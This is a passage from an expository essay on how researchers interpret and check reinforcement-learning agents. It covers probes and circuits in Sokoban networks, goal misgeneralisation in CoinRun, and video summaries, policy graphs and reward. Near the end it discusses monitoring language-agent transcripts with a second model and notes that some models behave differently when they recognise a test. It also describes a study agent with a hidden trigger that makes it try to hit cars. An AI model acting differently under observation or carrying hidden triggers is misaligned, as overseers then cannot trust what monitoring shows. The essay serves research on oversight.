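To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" weights at squares on the short route and the weights for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels where the long route was a longer walk for the agent and 200 where it was a longer path for pushing a box. For comparison, they repeated the edits with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

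| Layer edited | Longer walk, trained probe | Longer walk, untrained probe | Longer push, trained probe | Longer push, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison with random edits matters because they succeeded surprisingly often. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points on the walking levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can sometimes divert the agent from it. Still, edits using the trained probes did much better in most cases and redirected whole episodes, so the agent does seem to act on the information the probes decode. The evidence is weakest for pushing routes in the first layer. The 200 levels of each kind are also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, which limits their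 variety.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism that produces the plans in a separately trained DRC network. The network's input is a 10-by-10 image with one pixel per square, or 300 numbers. Its output layers have about 800,000 parameters, and the published equations imply roughly 350,000 more in the layers before them. The network is therefore less than a third of the size of the Atari networks in *Deep Neuroevolution*.

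The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels by hand and found that they could read much of the plan without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will later move right. They classed 59 channels as path channels. Of these, 20 represent the movements of boxes, 10 represent the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight represent the next action, eight mostly mark targets, and 21 have no label.

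The weights between these channels form small grids called kernels, which calculate a new activation at each square from the activations around it. Suppose a row of squares has a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. One set of kernels detects the box and activates the "box right" channel at square 2. It also detects the target and activates the same channel at square 5, from which a push to the right would put the box on the target. Other kernels then extend the route by one square at each end, forwards from 2 to 3 and backwards from 5 to 4. The channel is now active on squares 2 to 5, which is a complete plan for pushing the box onto the target.

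Walls produce negative activations, which stop a route from growing through them. The same kernels that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, so a dead end weakens and another route can take its place. When two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. The network then copies the boxes' routes into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Finally, it picks out the move planned for the agent's current square.

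Sometimes two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, so the network must represent two moves for that square. It has short-term channels for moves up to about ten steps ahead and long-term channels for later ones. The network keeps the later move in a long-term channel until the first box has crossed, then transfers it to a short-term one.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues checked their labels by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing this from the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The difference in the number of channels could explain only part of that gap, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

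They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action on a single step. This worked 99.7% of the time for the channels that pass the next action to the output, which is unsurprising because they are so near the end of the calculation. It worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for earlier probes. The researchers think those probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, like the unused second bit in Alternating. The agent channels score lower partly because they affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box. These rates can't be compared with those in the table, where the agent had to follow a new route for a whole episode.

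The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in Sokoban and usually takes short routes. One experiment showed that it does so because the network finishes building short routes first, rather than because it compares their lengths. The researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter.

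This also affects the sense in which the agent plans. Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. The network clearly forms such sequences and lets them influence its actions, but its evaluation is cruder. It suppresses routes that hit walls and favours those that connect early, but does not seem to store path costs. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. They do so partly because they treat the path activations as estimates of value, though they acknowledge that these differ from ordinary estimates of future reward.

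The analysis also helped with unfamiliar levels, where reading an implementation should be most valuable. Earlier work had found, by running the agent, that it fails on zigzag mazes larger than 15 by 15. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the activations inside the network fade as a route grew longer than any in training. They multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, and the agent could then solve such mazes up to 25 by 25. They needed to understand the mechanism to find this cause and repair it.

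The researchers do not know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes makes it choose a different and worse plan. The channel labels are only approximate. When the researchers predicted each channel's activations from future movements and the objects on the board, the average correlation with the real values was 66.4% for box channels and 50.8% for agent channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because their simple method ignores rejected routes and gradual changes in activation.

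Kanervisto and colleagues' claim that the usual methods fail in high-dimensional environments is therefore too strong when the method is reading the implementation. Researchers can now describe how a network turns an input of 300 or 448 numbers, well above a few dozen, into actions. But Sokoban is an unusually convenient case. Each square has its own pixel or short list of numbers, and the network keeps the layout of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. An Atari frame has 33,600 pixels, and an object can cover many of them.

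### Other training runs and other agents

To see whether other networks worked in the same way, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC networks trained from different random seeds. Labelling another 384 channels by hand would have been slow, so they wrote a program to do it. For each channel, the program measures how well the activations separate squares where a particular movement will happen from squares where it won't. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and the program labels a channel if its score is above 0.95.

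The program found 28 to 36 planning channels in each of the four networks. It also found kernels that extend routes in all of them and, in most, competing directions that suppress each other. On the original network, its labels for box and agent channels matched the human ones with an F1 score of 73.7%. This is good evidence that the main mechanism does not depend on one particular random seed. However, the program searches only for structures that people have already found, so it would miss a different way of planning. The evidence is also limited because all five networks share a design and a task.

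Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether agents in general learn to plan. Saulières distinguishes explanation methods that work for only one type of policy from those that treat the agent as a black box. Looking up "box right" in a DRC network belongs to the first type. It would not work on a decision tree, or on a network evolved by NEAT that has no grid of channels. Even in another DRC network, the matching channel can have a different number, because reordering units does not change the policy.

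Following one network through training is easier, because its channels tend to keep their roles. Bush and colleagues repeated their probing on 50 checkpoints, one for every million steps early in training. The better the probes could read a checkpoint's plans, the more extra levels it solved when given time to think. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked how channels for different directions affect each other. If a is the average weight connecting a direction's channels to themselves and b is the average weight connecting them to other directions, their index is

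(a − b) / (|a| + |b|).

The index is 1 whenever a is positive and b is negative, and −1 when the signs are reversed. It rose from −1 to 1 within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. This jump looks more sudden than the change in the weights, because the index ignores their size when their signs differ. Both weights were close to zero at first and kept growing in magnitude long after the index had reached 1.

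A computer could calculate this index for thousands of checkpoints in little time, so even the claim about large numbers needs a qualification. Once people have understood one network, they can quickly measure a known feature across many closely related networks, but producing a new explanation of each one takes much longer. Kanervisto and colleagues compared about 30,000 policies. If each had 96 channels and a researcher spent one minute on every channel, the work would take 48,000 hours, or 24 years at 2,000 hours a year. A minute is surely too little, and it leaves no time for studying the connections between channels or testing the labels.

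### Automated circuit discovery

Automation has gone further in research on language models. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour, such as completing "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a book to" with "Alice". They pair this sentence with an altered one that has a different answer. Then they run the network on the original sentence and replace the signal on one connection after another with the signal from the altered sentence. If the prediction stays the same, the circuit does not need that connection.

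GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 32,000 connections between its main components, so testing each one by hand is impractical. The program ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the behaviour being studied. Faster methods estimate the effect of every connection in a few passes through the network. All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour.

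Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a program that finds circuits in GPT-2 small. It starts from the 3,000 connections that a faster method ranks highest, and removes them singly or in batches. Its reward favours small circuits that preserve the model's predictions. Faithfulness is

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut,

where KL measures how far the circuit's predictions differ from those of the whole model, and KL_cut is the same difference with every connection cut. A perfect copy therefore scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0.

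Khadka trained the program on 12 behaviours and tried it on seven new ones. With no further training, it found a circuit of 628 connections for choosing the right pronoun, with a faithfulness of 0.997. For a harder reasoning task, the circuit had 1,175 connections and a faithfulness of 0.826. For the six behaviours with published circuits, the circuits it found at this stage contained most or all of the components earlier researchers had identified. After brief extra training, the seven circuits had between 290 and 700 connections and faithfulness between 0.892 and 0.995.

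So far, this saves only a limited amount of work. Khadka reports that searching separately for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits with less computation. The program automates only the search, so a person with a list of 290 connections still has to work out what the components do. Taufeeque and colleagues did that part by hand in the Sokoban work, and their labelling program could take over some of it for new seeds only because they had already done it once.

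Khadka's results concern a language model, while the Sokoban labelling program works on control policies, so applying the circuit search to a Sokoban agent would take more than running the same code. Each of Khadka's behaviours is a single prediction after a short text, and the search used 20 pairs of original and altered texts per behaviour. A Sokoban plan unfolds over many moves, and the network keeps it in memory from one step to the next. Someone would first have to decide which part of the agent's behaviour to trace, then construct pairs of boards, with matching memories, that differ in the right way.

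## Watching the agent act

People have to notice a behaviour before they can trace it through a network, and they mostly do so by watching the agent run. A video can show things that nobody thought to measure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for every chest it opened in a maze, where each chest uses up one key. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. The score for such an episode shows only that a chest stayed shut. A video can also reveal that a policy scores well by exploiting a flaw in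 the scoring.

### Comparing videos in a grid

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) presents the Atari Zoo, a collection of networks trained by seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three training runs for each algorithm and game. The networks have nearly the same design and receive the same kind of input. The accompanying software arranges videos in a grid, with one column for each algorithm and one row for each run, so a person can compare 21 agents playing the same game on one screen.

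In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen. Three of the algorithms were A2C, a genetic algorithm and evolution strategies, a method that repeatedly tries random changes to a network's weights and shifts the weights towards the changes that score well. In all nine runs of these three, the submarine dives to the bottom and shoots fish until it runs out of oxygen. The algorithms that estimate the value of each action, as Q-learning does, produced more sophisticated players.

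Surprisingly, three very different algorithms reached the same poor strategy. A table of scores would not have revealed this, since players can earn similar scores in different ways. *Deep Neuroevolution* suggests that evolution strategies settle on never surfacing because surfacing reduces the agent's reward for a while. It also suggests that learning the values of actions can avoid this trap. The grid makes that idea plausible, but three runs per algorithm in one game do not test it.

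"The same strategy" is also a loose description. Such and colleagues trained an image classifier to guess which algorithm had produced a single frame of a game. In Seaquest, it confused A2C, the genetic algorithm and evolution strategies with one another more than it confused the other algorithms, as the videos would suggest. But its F1 score, averaged over all the algorithms, was 0.88, so most frames contained some clue to which algorithm produced them. The score may be inflated, because neighbouring frames look almost alike and some test frames may have come from the same episodes as the training frames. Even so, a person who sees nine submarines run out of oxygen in the same way may miss differences that a program can detect.

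### How many clean episodes are enough?

Watching is a poor way to rule out rare failures. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its episodes, and that the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

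The toy-Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted won all 50 of its test games, a result still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, an observer needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure. At 30 seconds each, these take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, for one policy. If one failure occurs in n episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the observer needs roughly 47,000 episodes to rule out the same rate.

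A program can count falls or crashes far more quickly than a person can, but it counts only the kinds of failure that someone has specified, so much of the benefit of watching is lost. The bound also depends on the observer recognising every failure, and it applies only to episodes that start and unfold under the same conditions as the ones observed. Brittle Up would pass 30 million episodes from S and still stand motionless if someone put it in l1.

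### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues showed the same problem in networks that play from pixels. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The trained agents reached it reliably and looked competent.

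The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, the agent keeps its skills but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach, so it earns little reward. An agent that failed in capability would instead blunder into enemies or get stuck. During training, "move right" and "get the coin" required the same actions, so neither the reward nor a video of those levels could show which of the two the agent had learned.

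Counting coins after the change can also mislead, because the coin often lies on the way and an agent can get it without aiming for it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly compared their agent with a policy that treats the coin as invisible, and the agent missed the coin slightly less often than that policy would.

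The agent's wrong goal might also have been to reach the wall at the end of the level rather than to move right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so by the rule above, the rate at which it stops at the wall is probably below about 3%. PPO trains a second output, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so looking inside the network would have wrongly suggested that the agent was heading for the wall.

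Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a trajectory τ looks goal-directed. They compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over possible policies d.

p_agent is the probability of the trajectory if the policy is pursuing some reward, and it is compared with the trajectory's probability if the policy is an arbitrary rule. The weights η are how plausible each reward or policy was before the trajectory was observed. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it gets little reward and p_agent is the larger of the two probabilities on average. In a small grid, a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues say the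 calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on what the agent did when they changed the levels.

Agents became much better at going for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to handle a coin anywhere. An observer who watched only standard levels could hardly tell such an agent from one that ignores coins.

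### Same behaviour, different causes

In CoinRun, the researchers had to change the environment to find out what the agent was responding to. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) turned this into a general method. An analyst proposes a cause of the behaviour, changes that factor in a simulator while leaving the others alone, and measures what the agent does. The analyst does not need access to the agent's implementation.

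One environment is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of the left or right arm. In agent A's training mazes, the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which side the pill was on. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and side. In mazes with the same pairing as agent A's training mazes, both agents go to the pill almost every time, so a viewer can't tell which of them is following the floor.

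The difference between observing and intervening is visible in the formulas. Let T be the arm that the agent chooses, R the side of the pill and F the floor. In ordinary episodes,

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f | R = left),

where the sum runs over the two floors. Since only one floor ever occurs with a pill on the left, the sum has a single term. If the experimenter moves the pill independently of the floor, the last factor becomes P(F = f), which is one half for each floor. The sum now also includes mazes where floor and pill disagree. An agent that follows the floor goes the right way in about half of the mazes, and agent A did so with a probability of 0.536.

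Two more experiments followed the same pattern. In one, a cue at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way the agent should turn at the end, where the cue was out of view. In the other, the agent had to find a reward in a square room. The table gives each agent's estimated probability of reaching the reward before and after the intervention. The maze and corridor figures are for rewards on the left.

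| Intervention | Agent | Ordinary episodes | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the pill independently of the floor | A, trained with matching floors | 0.996 | 0.536 |
| Move the pill independently of the floor | B, trained on all combinations | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Push the agent to the opposite wall | With internal memory | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Push the agent to the opposite wall | Without internal memory | 0.990 | 0.107 |
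| Move the reward to the north of the room | Trained with rewards everywhere | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Move the reward to the north of the room | Trained with rewards in the south | 0.965 | 0.230 |

In the corridor, an agent without memory can turn the right way long after the cue has disappeared, so a viewer will naturally but wrongly conclude that it remembers the cue. The agent moves to one side of the corridor when it sees the cue and later turns towards the nearer wall. Its position stores information, as the memory bit does in Alternating. A push across the corridor erases that information, and the agent then almost always turns the wrong way.

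Sometimes a single intervention is only weak evidence. In another experiment, two agents, red and blue, step left or right at the same moment. One, the leader, chooses at random, and the other usually copies it. However many steps the analyst watches, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.5. If the analyst forces red to go left and blue goes right, the probability rises to 0.823. If blue goes left too, it falls only to 0.361, because blue would go left half the time even if it were the leader. Five interventions with that second result would lower the probability to about 5%.

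Déletang and colleagues say that observation alone can't answer any of the questions in their experiments. This is true of the episodes they observed, because those episodes varied too little. If floor and pill had varied independently from the start, as in agent B's training, watching agent A would have been enough. Interventions help because they deliberately create the missing cases.

Changing the environment works best when the analyst already suspects the right cause. Moving the pill shows that agent A isn't following the pill, but Déletang and colleagues point out that finding what the agent follows instead can be much harder. Their environments have only a few objects to vary. The method also requires a simulator the analyst can alter. Such and colleagues say that changing the rules of an Atari game means programming in the console's assembly language, so in their tests they added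 noise to the image instead. Without a simulator, Déletang and colleagues can predict what an agent would have done only by assuming it resembles others they have studied.

### The cost of watching 30,000 policies

Watching one 30-second episode of each of Kanervisto and colleagues' 30,000 policies would take 250 hours. At 100 episodes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or twelve and a half years at 2,000 hours a year. Even then, a policy that never failed in its 100 episodes could still fail 3% of the time. Watching 30,000 episodes of each policy would take 7.5 million hours. These totals exclude the time needed to describe what happened and any episodes with a moved coin or a blocked route.

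Showing 21 videos at once in a grid cuts the viewing time from 250 hours to about 12. The viewer would probably notice a submarine that never surfaces, but might well miss a brief odd movement in one corner of the grid. Faster playback also saves time but makes brief behaviour easier to miss. Researchers have therefore tried to choose what people watch.

### Showing people the important moments

The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes its output as a set of k short trajectories, each containing a fixed number of consecutive states and the agent's actions in them. HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips around the states with the greatest importance,

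I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between the estimated returns of the best and the worst action. VIPER weights states in nearly the same way when it copies a network into a tree.

Amir and Amir tested highlight clips of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that people who watched the highlights could tell which agents played better, and did so more successfully than with other summaries. It also notes that such clips show the agent's best performance, and that studies of this kind mostly asked people how proficient an agent seemed. Ranking three agents by skill is much easier than predicting what one of them will do.

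In the fork example, the importance formula can assign zero importance to the one decision that distinguishes Up from Down, the choice at S. With a discount factor of 0.9 and accurate values for the best possible play, both actions at S are worth 0.81, so the importance of S is zero. In u2, going forward is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9, so its importance is 0.1. A short summary would therefore favour u2 and might leave out S. The formula also needs a value estimate for every action, which a network evolved by a genetic algorithm usually doesn't provide. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) uses a different measure, under which a state is important if switching to a baseline policy there would greatly change the later reward.

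Some studies set people harder tasks. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants saw a summary of an agent's actions in a grid or a simulator of HIV treatment, then predicted its actions in states the summary left out. The paper also calculated how well a program could predict the missing actions by imitating those in the summary. The program got between two (22%) and seven (78%) of the nine test states right, depending on the environment and how the summary was chosen. A summary that suits one way of generalising from examples can therefore be of little use to a viewer who generalises differently.

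*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asked people to find a hidden fault. Its simulated driving agent followed a normal policy until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane above another car, and then switched to a policy that, in one version, tried to hit other cars. Participants had to identify the trigger using 40 videos sorted by HIGHLIGHTS importance. This task is much closer to an inspector's job than ranking agents by skill, but finding the trigger this way still requires it to occur somewhere in the recordings.

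### Showing where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents may care most about where they differ. *I Don't Think So* (2021) introduced summaries of disagreement, which show situations where two agents would act differently. On the fork, a summary of Up and Down would show S.

In the paper's user study, participants who watched separate highlights of each agent struggled to pick the better player of Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. Those who watched the agents' disagreements did much better. They again had a significantly higher success rate in another comparison (p = 0.014), but not in every comparison. The paper's overall claim is that disagreements are at least as useful as highlights. More participants found the disagreements helpful and free of irrelevant material, but participants found the highlights more pleasant to watch.

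Comparing Up and Brittle Up along their own trajectories would produce an empty summary, because they disagree only on the lower route, which neither takes. The method also does not suit large collections of policies. Ten-second summaries of all 450 million pairs among 30,000 policies would take 1.25 million hours to watch. Comparing every policy with one reference policy would take about 83 hours, but would not show directly how the other policies differ from each other.

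### Turning episodes into a graph

Another approach is to condense many episodes into a diagram called a policy graph. It has a node for each type of situation the agent encountered and arrows for the actions it took, labelled with how often each action occurred and what followed. People can use the graph to find out what the agent does in a given situation, when it takes a given action, and why it did not take another one.

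Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, tested policy graphs on the cart-pole task. They used ten true-or-false descriptions from earlier work, such as "the pole is falling left" and "the cart is moving right". For each trained network, they built a graph from 2,000 recorded episodes of up to 200 steps. To check the resulting explanations, they built a second agent that looks up the current situation in the graph and takes the action recorded most often there. The earlier work had instead compared its explanations with sentences written by human experts.

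At first this agent often dropped the pole or ran off the track. The researchers concluded that the ten descriptions could not express a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving, so they added two descriptions for a pole stuck to one side. As printed, these apply only if the pole's velocity is exactly zero, so the working program presumably allowed some tolerance. The gap became apparent when a program had to act on the descriptions, and Climent and colleagues say this suggests that human validation might not be enough.

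With twelve descriptions, the agents that followed the graphs kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.16% of episodes, nearly matching the original networks' 78.65%. Random actions never succeeded. But when both kinds of agent started from the same positions, the correlation between them was only 0.26 for how far the cart moved and 0.55 for the motion of the pole. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph describes the general strategy but may be wrong about particular episodes. The agents succeeded about equally often but moved the cart differently, much as a copied tree can match a network's return without matching its behaviour.

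A computer built these graphs for 105 networks and could build them for thousands. Finding good descriptions is harder. Even for cart-pole, which has only four numbers per state, ten plausible descriptions missed something essential. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface that answers similar questions with pictures, and reports that it helped non-experts understand and trust an agent's decisions more than text did. The paper excludes pixel-based environments because turning pixels into features that people can interpret is still an open problem.

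### Making recordings easier to search

In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues gave 68 students recordings of a simulated car driving through traffic on a grid. Half had a tool that marks situations that will lead to a crash within three steps unless a vehicle changes speed. The other half saw plain recordings of the car's path.

In the first part, the students had 20 minutes to classify seven situations, for example as an avoidable accident or one caused by a slippery road. The group with the tool did better on most questions, but no difference was statistically significant (p-values from 0.08 to 1.00). In the second part, they had 30 minutes to find one example of each type. The group with the tool gave about 15% more correct answers, and 90.14% of its correct answers came with an accurate explanation. These differences were significant at the 99%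 level.

The tool clearly helped people find situations, but there is only weak evidence that it helped them judge a situation in front of them. It could direct their attention because its designers had decided in advance what to mark, such as an approaching collision, a car standing still or damaged tyres.

### Reading the transcripts of language agents

Agents built on language models act by producing text, including commands that run on a computer, so a transcript can record the commands, their results and the agent's stated reasons. These recordings can be very large. *Atlas* (2026) tested an interface for reviewing a research agent's work with 14 people and 28 runs. On average, a run lasted 83.9 minutes and left 170.4 artifacts, such as retrieved papers, along with 22.2 postponed options and 6.2 that the agent had ruled out. The interface draws each run as a branching path, with a card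 for each step that summarises what the agent did, why, and what it learned. The reader can also ask questions about each step.

A video of Seaquest doesn't provide stated reasons, but these are also part of the agent's output. An agent that wrote "I am going left because the pill is there" might still be following the floor, and the analyst would have to move the pill to find out.

*AgentGUI* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately people can find facts in transcripts. Eight participants each answered 14 or 15 questions on each of two runs, using a new interface for one and an existing dashboard for the other. The questions covered things like how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and what had gone wrong. This is a sound way to compare interfaces, because the answers are either right or wrong. However, each question tells participants what to look for, so the test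 shows little about whether they would notice something unexpected.

When there are thousands of runs, a second language model can read the transcripts and flag the suspicious ones. If it flags none, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the model misses failures. If it catches a share s of all failures, n unflagged transcripts put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. If it misses half of all failures, 60,000 unflagged transcripts are needed to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

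False alarms also create work. If 30,000 transcripts contain three real failures and the reader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, people would have to check about 300 harmless transcripts to find the three failures. To measure what share of failures the reader catches, researchers need transcripts in which they already know the failures, for instance because they planted them. A reader that catches all of 60 planted failures could still miss up to 5% of similar failures, and perhaps a much larger share of kinds that nobody thought to plant. Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a perfect reader could find nothing wrong in the test transcripts of a model that misbehaves in ordinary use.

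## Reward as a description of behaviour

A program can add up rewards, so nobody has to watch videos or read transcripts to compute a policy's return. The sum is equally easy to compute whether the policy is a decision tree or a network, and whether it works from pixels or from four numbers. Running each of 30,000 policies for 100 episodes of 200 steps takes 600 million steps. Sixteen processors that each simulate 10,000 steps a second would finish in just over an hour, whereas a person would need years to watch the episodes. Comparing the returns of two policies then takes one subtraction, so comparing all 450 million pairs is manageable.

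Return is also the right measure of success when the task is well specified. A Pong player with a return of 21, the highest possible, has won every point, whatever its network looks like inside. Kanervisto and colleagues call reward the de facto standard for comparing policies, and they used it to check their own method. If two policies earn substantially different average rewards in the same environment, they must behave differently. But the size of the gap can mislead, because a small difference in behaviour can produce a large difference in reward. In one example from Kanervisto and colleagues, two robots solve a maze, but only one presses the button at the end that is required for the reward.

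Reward takes little effort to measure only if a program can check success. In 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, added tasks that require judgement to its tests. In one, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Such scoring takes expert time, so it doesn't scale to thousands of policies any better than watching them does.

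### Return as a weighted sum

To see how much a return leaves out, it helps to write it in terms of state-action occupancy. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less in the same proportion as later rewards. If r(s, a) is the average reward for that action in that state, the average return is

J = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a),

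summed over all states and actions. The factor in front is the same for every policy. Without discounting, the average length of an episode takes its place, and that can vary between policies.

On the fork, all five policies take three steps per episode and earn a return of 1. Up spends a third of its steps going up at S, a third going forward in u1 and a third going forward in u2. Only the last of these brings a reward, so Up's return is 3 × ⅓ × 1 = 1. Down earns the same return on the lower route. Over many episodes, Coin spends a sixth of its steps going forward in u2 and a sixth going forward in l2, so its return is 3 × (⅙ + ⅙) × 1 = 1. Brittle Up has the same occupancy as Up, and Alternating has the same occupancy as Coin, so they also earn 1.

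Even a very slow policy can earn a return of 1. An agent that goes forward only 1% of the time in the route cells and otherwise waits needs 201 steps on average to reach the goal, but the delay does not affect its undiscounted return. A discount factor of 0.9 would reduce this agent's return to about 0.007 and the returns of the other five to 0.81 each, so those five would still tie.

### How many policies share a return?

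Suppose an environment has one state and three actions, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle, which has two dimensions. The policies that average a reward of 1 per step take the first and third actions equally often. They form a line across the triangle, from the policy that always takes the second action to the one that chooses between the other two with equal probability. Only the policy that always takes the third action averages 2, and it is a corner of the triangle.

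Now take a grid with 25 states and four actions, in which the agent can reach every state. An occupancy consists of 100 numbers, one for each combination of state and action. They cannot vary freely, because the time an agent spends in a state has to match how often it arrives there. For each state s′,

Σ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) ρ(s, a).

The sum on the left runs over the actions in s′, and the one on the right runs over all states and actions. μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. There are 25 of these equations, one per state, and for γ below 1 none of them follows from the others, which leaves 100 − 25 = 75 dimensions. The condition that all the shares sum to 1 follows from adding up the 25 equations, so it doesn't remove another dimension. Counting the free action probabilities also gives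 75, because each state has four that sum to 1, so three are free, and 25 × 3 = 75.

Knowing the agent's return exactly adds one more linear equation, which reduces the set of possible occupancies from 75 dimensions to 74. This assumes that the reward favours some policies over others and that the return lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible. The equation then cuts through the interior of the set, as the line cut through the triangle.

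The highest return, however, can determine the occupancy completely. The set of occupancies has flat sides and corners, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. As the required return rises, the slice moves towards the boundary of the set, and at the maximum it may touch the set at a single corner. If several occupancies tie for best, it touches an edge or a larger side. With discounting, the best occupancies on the fork form an edge, with Up's at one end, Down's at the other and Coin's halfway along. Even a unique best occupancy fixes the agent's actions only in the states the agent visits, so it can't distinguish Up from Brittle Up.

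Returns just below the maximum can also be informative. Write V*(s) for the best possible return from s, and Q*(s, a) for the return from taking a and then playing as well as possible. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, gives the shortfall of a policy from the best return J*:

J* − J = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

The bracket is the return lost by taking a instead of the best action. If every mistake loses at least δ, the policy makes mistakes at most a fraction (1 − γ)(J* − J)/δ of the time. Suppose the best return J* is 100, the policy's return J is 99, γ is 0.99 and a mistake loses at least 0.1. The policy then takes a best action at least 90% of the time. Researchers rarely know J* or δ in a large environment, and when several actions are equally good, the bound gives no information about which one the agent prefers.

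Kanervisto and colleagues' claim is therefore only partly right about reward. As they say, reward scales to thousands of policies but fails to describe behaviour. However, it fails even on a fork with six states, so high dimensionality is not the cause.

### Ten training runs with similar returns

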